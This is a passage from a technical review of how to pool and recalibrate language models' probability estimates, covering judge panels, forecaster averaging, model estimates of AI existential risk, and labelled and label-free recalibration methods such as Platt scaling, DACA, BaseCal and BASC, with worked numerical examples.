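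Li tested the idea on four sets of paired chatbot responses with 38 to 174 judges per set, using half of each set as labels. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, combining all 38 judges gave a Brier score of 0.229, and keeping only the three most accurate improved it to 0.148. After Li recalibrated the combined probabilities with a three-parameter formula, the full panel did better than the best five judges. Its log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer), was 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the five.

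These losses are surprisingly small. A log loss of 0.016 means the right answer typically got a probability of about 98 per cent, but before recalibration the full panel had picked the right response only 74 per cent of the time. A formula that changes only the combined probability could hardly achieve this unless nearly all the right answers had the same code in the data, in which case it could learn the code instead of anything about the judges. The comparison between the full panel and the best five is therefore weak evidence, even for people who have labels. Li does not recommend the method for questions without ground truth.

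*VoirDire* (2026) also reports that going from two judges to the full panel of up to 20 raised accuracy by 5.5 to 10 percentage points on six sets of yes-or-no or preference judgments. It reduced the error on five of six sets of numerical scores, but increased it on the sixth. The researchers refitted and tuned their method for each panel, so these gains may not carry over to a simple average. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) notes that a larger panel can add information but uses up more of the labels available for calibrating and checking it, which is a problem when labels are scarce.

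The best evidence on forecasts comes from Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They took 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and sorted them into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions. In each group they removed the strongest forecaster and tested whether any pair of the others could match it. They fitted the weights on about half of the questions and scored the results on the rest:

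| Result for pairs of weaker forecasters | Fitted weights | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with at least one pair as good as the strongest forecaster | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Pairs as good as the strongest forecaster | 28.1% | 6.2% |
| Pairs better than or equal to both of their members | 95.7% | 65.7% |

The group results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Peng and colleagues identified the successful pairs from their test scores. Some of the 1,121 pairs would have succeeded by luck, and a user would have to choose one in advance. Adding more forecasters also helped little. The number of successful groups rose from 11 to 12 with three forecasters and returned to 11 with four or five.

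The simple mean of two forecasters was at least as good as both of them 65.7 per cent of the time, which is probably the most useful figure for someone without labels. These forecasters were much better informed than the panel in Douven's experiment. On political questions, the strongest forecaster in each group had a Brier score between 0.075 and 0.111. So averaging a few competent models is a reasonable default, though it will seldom beat the best model available.

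### Agreement on a question nobody can check

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The wording came from a survey of AI researchers. The models' answers, reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), were remarkably similar, although the question is one of the most disputed about AI. Kauk ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access. Each answer included a probability, a 90 per cent interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

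| Group | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The choice between median and mean makes no difference for the models, but the researchers' mean is three times their median because a minority gave very high probabilities. The models' estimated risk can therefore be higher or lower than the researchers', depending on whether one compares medians or means.

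If the 241 models were independent, the standard error of their mean would be about 0.3 percentage points. But Kauk argues that they are not, and that their answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, including published expert polls, modified by the companies' training. Eighteen per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and more may have relied on them without saying so. The mean may therefore reflect the literature as it stood when the models were trained.

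Some of Kauk's results don't fit the idea that models simply repeat published figures. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 per cent for models costing $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2 per cent for those costing $16. Newer models agreed more closely with each other but gave wider intervals. Kauk considers whether recent models might have some real knowledge of what AI systems can do. The results are consistent with this, but also with newer models sharing more training data. One proposed test is to withhold published estimates from a model's training and see whether its answer changes. Kauk used only one English prompt, so part of the agreement may come from its wording.

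Models have sometimes disagreed on such questions. For *AI Predicts AGI* (2024), Davide, Torre and colleagues asked 16 leading models for the probability that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, would arrive by late 2030. The estimates ran from 3 per cent for Reka-Core to 47.6 per cent for GPT-4o, with a median of 12.5 per cent. They took an expert survey that had put the probability at 10 per cent by 2027 as support for the models' usefulness. That support is weak, because the dates differ and the models may have learned from such surveys.

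The two studies alone don't show that models have converged since 2024, because they used different questions and measured the range differently. The range from 3 to 47.6 per cent covers all the answers, while Kauk's leaves out the most extreme tenth. But within Kauk's sample, the standard deviation fell from 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 to 3.4 among later ones. Readers could at least tell from the wide spread in 2024 not to rely on any single model, which they can't tell from a narrow one.

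### A panel without labels

For a capability-threshold question, three to five strong models are probably enough. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the first five judges provided 90 per cent of the independent information in all nine. It makes sense to use models from different developers, but not to include a weak model merely because it is different. Each model's estimates should be averaged over prompts and runs before the models are combined, so that a model with more runs doesn't get more weight.

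Every model should receive the same evidence and answer in a separate conversation. If one of them then gives a very different estimate, its reasoning may show that it interpreted the question differently or used a relevant fact that the others did not. A second round can add that fact to every model's prompt and clarify the question if necessary, but it should leave out the other models' probabilities, which could pull the estimates toward agreement.

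Researchers should choose the pooling rule before anyone sees the answers. The mean is a sensible choice, and also reporting the median and the log-odds mean shows whether the choice of rule changes the result. For the invented panel, the report could read "mean 0.17, median 0.14, log-odds mean 0.14, five models, range 0.05 to 0.35, no extremizing". It should also list each model's estimate, because the same mean could come from four estimates near 0.05 and one of 0.65, and a reader would then want to know which model gave the 0.65 and why.

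## Recalibrating with labels from other questions

Even an average over many runs, prompts and models can be wrong in a predictable way. If claims that a model rated at 0.9 have come true only 80 per cent of the time, it makes sense to lower its next 0.9 to 0.8. *Recalibration* fits such a correction to questions with known answers and applies it to new estimates. A capability-threshold question has no label, so the labels have to come from other questions, and the correction helps only if the model makes similar errors on those questions and on the capability-threshold question.

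### Three ways to fit a correction

The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides log-odds by a single number T. If p is the original estimate and q the corrected one,

logit(q) = logit(p)/T

The analyst picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled questions.

*Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, fits a slope and an intercept:

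logit(q) = a × logit(p) + b

The intercept b can move all the estimates up or down, even across 0.5.

*Isotonic regression* assumes no formula for the correction. It fits a step function that never decreases as the original estimate rises, with step heights that minimise squared error. Suppose claims rated 0.6 came true 70 per cent of the time, and an equal number rated 0.7 came true 50 per cent of the time. A function matching those rates would decrease, so the method merges the two groups and gives both 0.6.

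Fitting each method to the twenty questions used earlier to explain ECE, ten at each of two estimates, shows how the methods differ:

| Original estimate | Observed frequency | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.97 (new claim) | Unknown | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The best T is 1.44, which corrects most of the error at 0.9 but makes the estimate of 0.3 less accurate, because the same T applies to both groups. Platt scaling has two parameters (a = 0.73, b = −0.23), so it can match both groups exactly. Isotonic regression also matches them, but it has no data above 0.9, so it normally gives the new claim the value of the last step.

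The intercept can make a large difference. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fits each method on 1,000 labelled examples. On one set of texts rated for emotional arousal, DeepSeek-R1-7B's token probability that its own answer was true had an ECE of 0.819. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.391, Platt scaling to 0.007 and isotonic regression to 0.003. The figures imply that only about one answer in nine was right, and no temperature can bring a high estimate below 0.5. But the Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.103, about the same as from giving every answer a probability of 0.12. The corrected estimates therefore matched accuracy on average but carried almost no information about which answers were right.

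### How many labels each method needs

A correction fitted on too few labels can damage good estimates. Suppose a model gives every claim either 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated, so the right T is 1. With 20 labels, chance variation in the fitted T can turn 0.8 into anything from 0.57 to 0.92 (a 95 per cent range). With 100 labels the range is 0.71 to 0.87, and with 1,000 it is 0.77 to 0.82. Platt scaling needs twice as many labels for the same precision in this example, because it fits the high and low estimates separately.

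For isotonic regression, the height of each step is a frequency measured only on the labels in that step. With 20 labels in a step, the standard error can be as large as 0.11, and with 100 it can be 0.05. A rough guide is therefore:

| Method | What is fitted | Errors it can correct | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | Estimates all too extreme or all too cautious | 100 or more |
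| Platt scaling | Slope and intercept | Also estimates too high or too low overall | 200 or more |
| Isotonic regression | The height of each step | Also errors that vary along the scale | 1,000 or more |

None of the methods can correct the order of two claims that the model ranks wrongly, unless the fitted Platt slope is negative, which would reverse the order of every pair.

### Results when the labels match the task

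In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested recalibration on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They fitted Platt scaling on 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025, then scored the corrected forecasts on 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Their version of Platt scaling multiplies the probability, rather than its log-odds, by the slope.

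| Method | Claude Sonnet 4, ECE | Claude Sonnet 4, Brier | Qwen3-32B, ECE | Qwen3-32B, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated probability | 0.104 | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.158 |
| Average of 3 runs (Claude) or 10 (Qwen) | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.143 |
| Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.129 | 0.079 | 0.142 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.129 | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.133 |

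Averaging barely changed Claude's calibration because the runs shared the same bias. Platt scaling removed about two thirds of the error, which is good evidence that a few parameters fitted on recent, similar questions can correct the next few months of forecasts.

The improvement looks less impressive compared with giving the same forecast for every question. In the test set, 83 per cent of the events resolved "No", so answering 0.17 every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.141. Claude's original forecasts did slightly worse than that, and its corrected ones did better. Qwen's forecasts only matched that score after Platt scaling. Much of the correction must have come from learning that most of these events don't happen. Claude ranked events that happened above events that didn't 72 per cent of the time, before and after Platt scaling.

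Human forecasts in the same study had an ECE of 0.055, worse than Claude's after correction, but a far better Brier score of 0.061. The crowd had some advantage because market prices kept reflecting news until a question closed, but Claude's lower ECE still does not mean that it was the better forecaster.

The last row of the table is Dai and colleagues' own method. Its calibrator is a small language model that reads the question and the original forecast, then outputs a range of possible probabilities as a mixture of Beta distributions. The mean is the corrected forecast and the variance measures uncertainty. The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide this range should be. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, so they fit any single outcome equally well, although the second is much wider. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to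 match the spread of human forecasts. Unlike the standard methods, it can correct different kinds of question differently, but it was trained on 7,824 questions that had both outcomes and human forecasts.

### The same multiplier in two systems

Some forecasters multiply the log-odds by a fixed number instead of fitting one. Multiplying by √3, or about 1.73, is the same as temperature scaling with T = 0.58. It raises an estimate of 0.70 (log-odds 0.85) to 0.81 (log-odds 1.47). By symmetry, 0.30 becomes 0.19, and 0.50 does not change.

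This multiplier worked well in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). In that system, several copies of a model search the news and make independent forecasts, a supervising model tries to resolve their disagreements, and a final step multiplies the log-odds by √3. Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed the value in 2022 in work on combining experts' forecasts. Alur and colleagues adopted it because their models hedged. In one run, OpenAI's o3 estimated that a 14-year-old swimming record had a more than 99 per cent chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast to 97 per cent to allow for unknowns.

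On 498 questions from ForecastBench, they compared the fixed multiplier with corrections fitted on the same benchmark (always leaving out the question being scored) and on a different one:

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Without correction, the system's Brier score was 0.1140. Superforecasters scored 0.1110, so the multiplier moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead, a difference small enough to be chance. To make the comparison fair, Alur and colleagues also multiplied the superforecasters' log-odds, and the system still scored better.

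*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) then applied the same √3 to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, whereas averaging ten runs improved it to 0.1417.

Whether the multiplier helps depends on how often the forecasts come true. Suppose a system gives 0.70 to many claims and the correction changes this to 0.81:

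| Share of the claims that are true | Brier score at 0.70 | Brier score at 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (the system hedges) | 0.150 | 0.129 |
| 70% (the system is calibrated) | 0.210 | 0.223 |
| 60% (the system is overconfident) | 0.250 | 0.285 |

The break-even point is halfway between the two estimates, at about 76 per cent. An adjustment this large can make estimates worse even when the system is a little too cautious.

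One likely reason for the opposite results is that the teams corrected different kinds of forecast. Alur and colleagues' uncorrected score is for an average of ten forecasts, and averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle. Judging by their uncorrected score, Yuan and colleagues corrected single runs, which are more extreme. The models and questions also differed, so averaging may not be the whole explanation. Dai and colleagues found that stated forecasts were overconfident rather than hedged, so it is not safe to assume that language models generally hedge.

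The multiplier also raised the average squared error between a statement and its negation by 61 per cent. If a model gives 0.70 to a claim and 0.30 to its negation, the corrected values of 0.81 and 0.19 still add up to 1. But if the model tends to agree with the prompt and gives 0.70 and 0.44, as in the earlier example, the corrected values are 0.81 and 0.40. The excess over 1 grows from 0.14 to 0.21 because moving estimates away from 0.5 widens any disagreement between them near the middle of the scale.

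### Moving a correction to different questions

Alur and colleagues' table shows that recalibration helps less when the labels come from another benchmark. Platt scaling kept about half of its improvement, while isotonic regression lost nearly all of it. More flexible methods can learn more details of one dataset that don't hold in another.

Dai and colleagues found that a correction fitted on other questions can also make calibration worse. They applied the corrections fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. The Kalshi questions were also yes-or-no questions about public events from the same period, but over half concerned finance, while most of the Metaculus and Polymarket questions concerned politics.

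The failure is probably due to a difference in how often the events happen. After Platt scaling, Qwen's forecasts were on the right side of 0.5 for 83 per cent of the original test questions but only 60 per cent of the Kalshi ones. A correction fitted to mostly "No" outcomes would fail in this way if Kalshi's outcomes were more evenly split. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, which takes the question as input, reduced the ECE on Kalshi to 0.059.

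The benefit also varies between models. In preliminary tests on ForecastBench, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found small gains from Platt scaling with Kimi K2.5. The gains were roughly twice as large when the model hadn't seen the crowd's forecast. A version with a separate offset for each source of questions did slightly better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither version gave a clear gain.

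*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024), an early method built specifically for such shifts, trains a small network on many labelled tasks to predict the best temperature for a new, unlabelled one. The network predicts a temperature from the language model's internal representation of each prompt, and the method averages these predictions over the task. A network trained on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B also improved the calibration of the 70B version. The method assumes that the new task resembles the training tasks, and it requires access to the model's internals, which most proprietary models don't offer.

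*BUDDY* (2026) is for people with a large set of older questions and a small set from the situation they care about. It fits corrections on the large set, with separate temperatures for different groups of questions, and then gives more weight to the examples that most resemble the small set. It assumes that the two sets involve the same task and overlap.

Overlap matters because weighting can only emphasise examples that exist. Suppose 10 of 1,000 old labels closely resemble the new questions and get a weight of 50 each, while the other 990 get 0.1. The effective number of labels is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

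(10 × 50 + 990 × 0.1)² / (10 × 50² + 990 × 0.1²) ≈ 14

Fourteen labels are too few to fit even a temperature reliably. Weighting the old questions won't help if none of them resembles the new one.

### When ability jumps

For capability thresholds, the available labels mostly come from earlier systems and easier tests. Even when the questions look the same, the answers can differ for a new system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run with their safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’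 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The test is relevant to OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, but after preliminary tests it said it could not rule out that level for Astra.

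Suppose a language model gives a 0.3 probability that each of 20 older systems would solve a hard network, and only one does. An intercept of −2.10 corrects 0.3 to 0.05, which matches the success rate of those 20 systems. The language model is then given a new system's strong results on easier tests, and its estimate for that system is 0.8. The same intercept lowers this to 0.33. The correction cancels most of the new evidence because it was fitted when such evidence didn't exist.

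Results on easier tests can help predict a jump in performance without showing how large it will be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real systems. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on Easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on Medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were almost the same at the first three levels, so they could not have been used to predict that success would rise most on Easy challenges.

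All-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate such jumps. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one independently 90 per cent of the time, it finishes the whole attack in 3 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes in 72 per cent. On an earlier 32-step network, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Where a test records individual steps, it is better to also ask for probabilities about those, because step results change more gradually and provide more labels. However, steps from the same attempt are related, so 32 of them provide much less information than 32 independent labels.

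### Checking a borrowed correction

A correction that improves the questions it was fitted on has passed a very easy test. Before using it on a capability threshold, it is worth doing the following:

1. Fit on older systems and test on newer ones. A random split puts every generation on both sides and hides the shift that matters.
2. Leave out one whole test suite or question source at a time. Dai and colleagues' Platt scaling looked excellent until they tried it on Kalshi.
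3. Compare the result with no correction, and with a constant equal to the share of true claims among the labels. If the constant does as well, the correction has mostly learned that share, which may be different for the new system.
4. Use questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, and check that its searches don't reveal the answers. Alur and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b owed an apparently outstanding score to leaks that affected 57 per cent of the benchmark. A correction fitted on such forecasts would treat unjustified confidence as justified.
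5. Keep the model version, prompt and number of averaged runs the same as for the target question.
6. Refit the correction on different groups of systems. If the slope is 0.7 for some and 1.4 for others, the labels don't even show whether to make the estimate more or less extreme, and it should stay as it is.

With only a few older systems, the first and last checks will often be inconclusive. The main estimate should then be the uncorrected one, with the corrected value beside it and the source of the labels stated, for example "0.72 uncorrected, 0.84 after multiplying log-odds by √3, a factor tested on news forecasts".

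## Recalibrating without labels

When no labelled questions resemble the one we care about, we need another basis for correcting a model's estimates. Several recent methods compare them with another model's estimates, the model's own repeated answers, or its answers to logically related questions. Each method relies on an assumption about the truth, and its corrections are less reliable when that assumption is wrong.

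### Why post-training causes overconfidence

The reference model is usually the base version of the post-trained model. Base models tend to be less accurate but better calibrated, probably because pretraining and post-training reward different things.

Suppose the next word after a certain question in the training text is "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent. Pretraining minimises log loss, which is lowest on average when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. Now suppose post-training gives a reward of 1 for the answer a rater prefers, and 60 per cent of raters prefer "yes". A model that answers "yes" with probability p receives an average reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. The reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty although the evidence hasn't changed. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting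 point, which weakens this effect.

Rewards can't fully explain overconfidence, because it appears before training involves any reward. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang et al., 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions after successive stages of post-training. The ECE was 0.149 after training on example answers, 0.251 after further training on preferences between answers, and 0.252 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A closely related base model, Llama 3 8B, had an ECE of 0.095 on the same questions.

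*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposed causes, including the collapse onto the preferred answer, biased reward models, fine-tuning data that overlaps with the pretraining data, and forgetting. It is not yet known which matters most.

### Fitting a temperature where two models agree

The simplest way to recalibrate a post-trained model using its base model is to choose the temperature that brings their probabilities as close as possible over many unlabelled questions. Luo and colleagues found that this overcorrects and leaves the post-trained model underconfident.

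The trouble comes from questions on which the two models disagree. Suppose the post-trained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.4. No temperature can move 0.95 below 0.5, so the closest match to 0.4 is 0.5, at an infinite temperature. Every such question raises the fitted temperature. Yet the base model's confidence in "no" is little evidence of how often the post-trained model is right when it answers "yes".

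Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models give the same answer. It then applies that temperature to all questions, including those where the models disagree.

This leaves two errors that may partly cancel. Suppose the base model gives a confidence of 0.7 to 100 answers and 70 of them are right. The post-trained model gives the same answer to 80 of the questions, and 64 of those shared answers are right. On the other 20, the base model is right 6 times and the post-trained model 10 times. A target of 0.7 is therefore too low for the shared answers, which are right 80 per cent of the time, and too high for the rest, where the post-trained model is right half of the time. Over all 100 questions the post-trained model is right 74 per cent of the time, which is close to the target, but the errors may not balance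 as well elsewhere.

DACA often works about as well as calibrating with labelled data. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, while temperature scaling with labels reached 0.097. The comparison slightly favours DACA because Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject, and the 1,531 validation questions gave the labelled method only about 27 labels per subject.

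The reference doesn't have to be the same model's base version. Luo and colleagues corrected GPT-4o with three small base models from other companies. GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and the best-calibrated reference gave the best result. Their experiment closest to judging a claim about a capability was a yes-or-no task in which models judged whether their own answers to questions about common misconceptions were correct. DACA reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B on this task from 0.310 to 0.052.

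### Rescoring answers with the base model

BaseCal discards the post-trained model's confidence. In its simpler version, the post-trained model generates an answer, the question and answer are fed to the base model, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens.

This requires running a second model on every question. A faster version learns to approximate the base model's output. Just before a model computes its token probabilities, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Tan and colleagues fed the same questions and answers to both models and fitted a linear map from the other model's final hidden states to the base model's. For a new answer, they apply the map and pass the result through the base model's output layer, which turns it into probabilities. Fitting the map requires questions but not their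 correct answers.

These are the ECEs for Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of questions:

| Question set | Original confidence | Rescored by base model | Mapped hidden states | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
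| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |

BaseCal nearly matches the labelled method on the first two sets but removes only about half of the error on the other three. On SQuAD, the model's overconfidence was 0.526, so it was right less than half of the time. The base model was evidently overconfident about these answers too, so copying its estimates could not remove all of the error.

The hidden-state map transfers well to new questions. Applying a map trained on one question set to another made no difference to ECE on average, whereas labelled temperature scaling became worse by 0.089. This shows only that the map still reproduces the base model's estimates on unfamiliar questions, where those estimates may be wrong.

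Rescoring can fail badly with models that reason at length. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) used base models to score the responses of five Qwen3 models to mathematics and factual questions. The calibration error (a root-mean-square version of ECE) was 0.22 to 0.33 when the base model scored the whole response and 0.41 to 0.66 when it scored only the final answer. Scores for whole responses ranked right answers above wrong ones only 34 to 43 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Zollo and colleagues suspect that long reasoning is too unlike the text that base models usually predict.

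A base model's probabilities can be well calibrated for its own answers but poorly calibrated for another model's. In an experiment by Kong and colleagues, the base version of Qwen3 8B had an ECE of 0.031 for its own answers to exam questions. When they used its probabilities for the post-trained model's answers, the ECE was 0.123, hardly better than the post-trained model's original 0.127.

### Correcting only what the reference contradicts

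Kong and colleagues' method compares the two models' estimates across a set of questions and makes the smallest correction that removes any contradiction between them. It is the only one of the three methods with a guarantee.

In their example, two models forecast whether investments will double in value. The stronger model gives 10 per cent to half the investments and 70 per cent to the other half. The reference model gives 50 per cent to all of them. If the reference model is calibrated, half the investments will double. But the stronger model's estimates average 40 per cent, so they can't also be calibrated.

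The true rates in the two halves could be any pair that averages 50 per cent, such as 10 and 90 or 50 and 50. The method picks the pair closest to the original estimates. For the Brier score, "closest" means the smallest average squared change, so the method adds 10 points to each estimate, giving 20 and 80 per cent.

If a fraction m of all the investments double, the Brier score improves by

0.2m − 0.09

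If the true rate m is 50 per cent, the correction improves the score by 0.01, no matter how the successes are divided between the two halves. If m is only 30 per cent, the reference was wrong and the same correction worsens the score by 0.03. The correction breaks even at 45 per cent, halfway between the two models' averages.

The guarantee is only that the estimates improve, and they may still be terrible afterward. Suppose every investment with the low estimate doubles and none of the others do. The reference is still calibrated, and the correction still lowers the Brier score by 0.01, but only from 0.65 to 0.64.

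Kong and colleagues call two models *mutually calibrated* if at least one possible set of outcomes would make both calibrated. Their theorem assumes that the reference is calibrated. Under that assumption, there is a correction that never worsens the expected score, and sometimes improves it, exactly when the models are not mutually calibrated. In that case, the smallest correction improves the score by at least its own size, which is 0.01 in the example.

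The proof is geometric. The possible true rates that a calibrated reference allows form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Moving a point from outside the set to the nearest point in it brings it closer to every point in the set, including the unknown truth.

Someone could also buy bets on the investments from the stronger model at an average price of 0.40 and sell them to the reference at 0.50, earning 0.10 per investment on average, whichever investments doubled. Such a certain profit is possible exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated.

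The theorem also shows that the method can miss overconfidence when errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Suppose the stronger model had given estimates of 10 per cent for one group and 90 for the other. Its average would match the reference, so no correction would be guaranteed to help. Yet if half of the investments in each group double, the model is badly overconfident, with a Brier score of 0.41 against 0.25 for the reference. Overconfidence about yes-or-no claims often takes this form. A more informative reference, with estimates of 40 per cent for one group and 60 for the other, would reveal the overconfidence.

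No real reference is perfectly calibrated, so Kong and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee. The improvement is at least

A − B√ε

where A is the improvement promised with a perfect reference, B measures how far the correction moves the estimates, and ε is the reference's average calibration error, added up over all possible answers. In the investment example, A is 0.01 and B is about 0.14, so the formula promises an improvement only if ε is below 0.005. The reference would have to be within a quarter of a percentage point of the true rate. We know from the direct calculation that an error of almost 5 points would be harmless, so the general formula is very cautious. Nobody can measure ε without labels in any case.

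### Three models against labelled scaling

Kong and colleagues tested the method on three post-trained models with about 8 billion parameters each, using their base versions as references. They collected both models' answers and confidence on 1,531 unlabelled questions for one benchmark and 9,741 for the other, and computed the correction in a few seconds. MMLU-Redux is a cleaned-up version of MMLU, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. The table shows ECE on separate test questions:

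| Model | Base version | Post-trained, uncorrected | Temperature scaling with labels | DACA | Smallest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MMLU-Redux* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.043 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.022 |
| *CommonsenseQA* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
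| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.057 |

The smallest correction beats labelled temperature scaling in three of the six comparisons. With LLaMA it removes only about half of the error, although LLaMA's base version has the lowest ECE of the three on both benchmarks. Kong and colleagues explain that this base model gave low confidence to unusually many of its answers, so it provided little information about which answers were right. Many sets of true rates are compatible with such a reference, and the smallest correction selects the nearest one. DACA did better with LLaMA because it assumes that one temperature fits all questions, which was roughly true for that model.

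A further test confirms that a reference has to be informative as well as calibrated. Kong and colleagues shuffled the answer options and used a reference that gave every option the same probability. This reference is perfectly calibrated but contains no information about which option is correct. It reduced LLaMA's ECE on MMLU-Redux only from 0.253 to 0.245.

Relying on DACA is risky because the base model may be poorly calibrated. This was true of Ministral on CommonsenseQA, probably because its base version was underconfident, and DACA left the ECE almost unchanged. The smallest correction lowered it much more, perhaps because it left confidence partway between that of an overconfident model and that of an underconfident one.

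If that is the reason, a plain average should also do well, and it does. On MMLU-Redux, keeping the post-trained model's answer but averaging the base and post-trained models' confidence in their own answers gave a better Brier score than the smallest correction for all three models. For LLaMA, averaging scored 0.176 and the smallest correction scored 0.212. Averaging requires running the base model on every new question, which adds a lot of computation for a busy chatbot but very little for a single important estimate.

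### Calibration to a model's own consistency

In Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), Zollo and colleagues use a model's agreement with itself in place of the right answer. The method needs no second model. An answer's *self-consistency* is how often the model would give it over an unlimited number of runs. Measuring this for one question takes many runs, but BASC needs only two per question because it pools many questions.

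Suppose a model gives its answers a token probability near 0.95 on 500 unlabelled questions, and two runs of the model agree on 350 of them. BASC then changes 0.95 to 0.70, the agreement rate, for future questions. It fits the correction for all probabilities by isotonic regression, using agreement in place of the label. Once the correction is fitted, a new question needs only one run.

The method guarantees that the corrected estimates approach calibration with respect to self-consistency as the number of unlabelled questions grows, whatever the original score was. However, the error bound shrinks slowly, roughly as the inverse sixth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about 64 times as many. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight at the sample sizes they used.

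How well the estimates match the truth also depends on the gap between consistency and accuracy, which the guarantee does not cover. Suppose a model gives the same answer in 90 per cent of runs on each of 100 threshold questions, and that answer is right for only 30 of them. BASC will correctly estimate the self-consistency of these answers as 0.9, but a confidence of 0.9 will be 60 percentage points too high.

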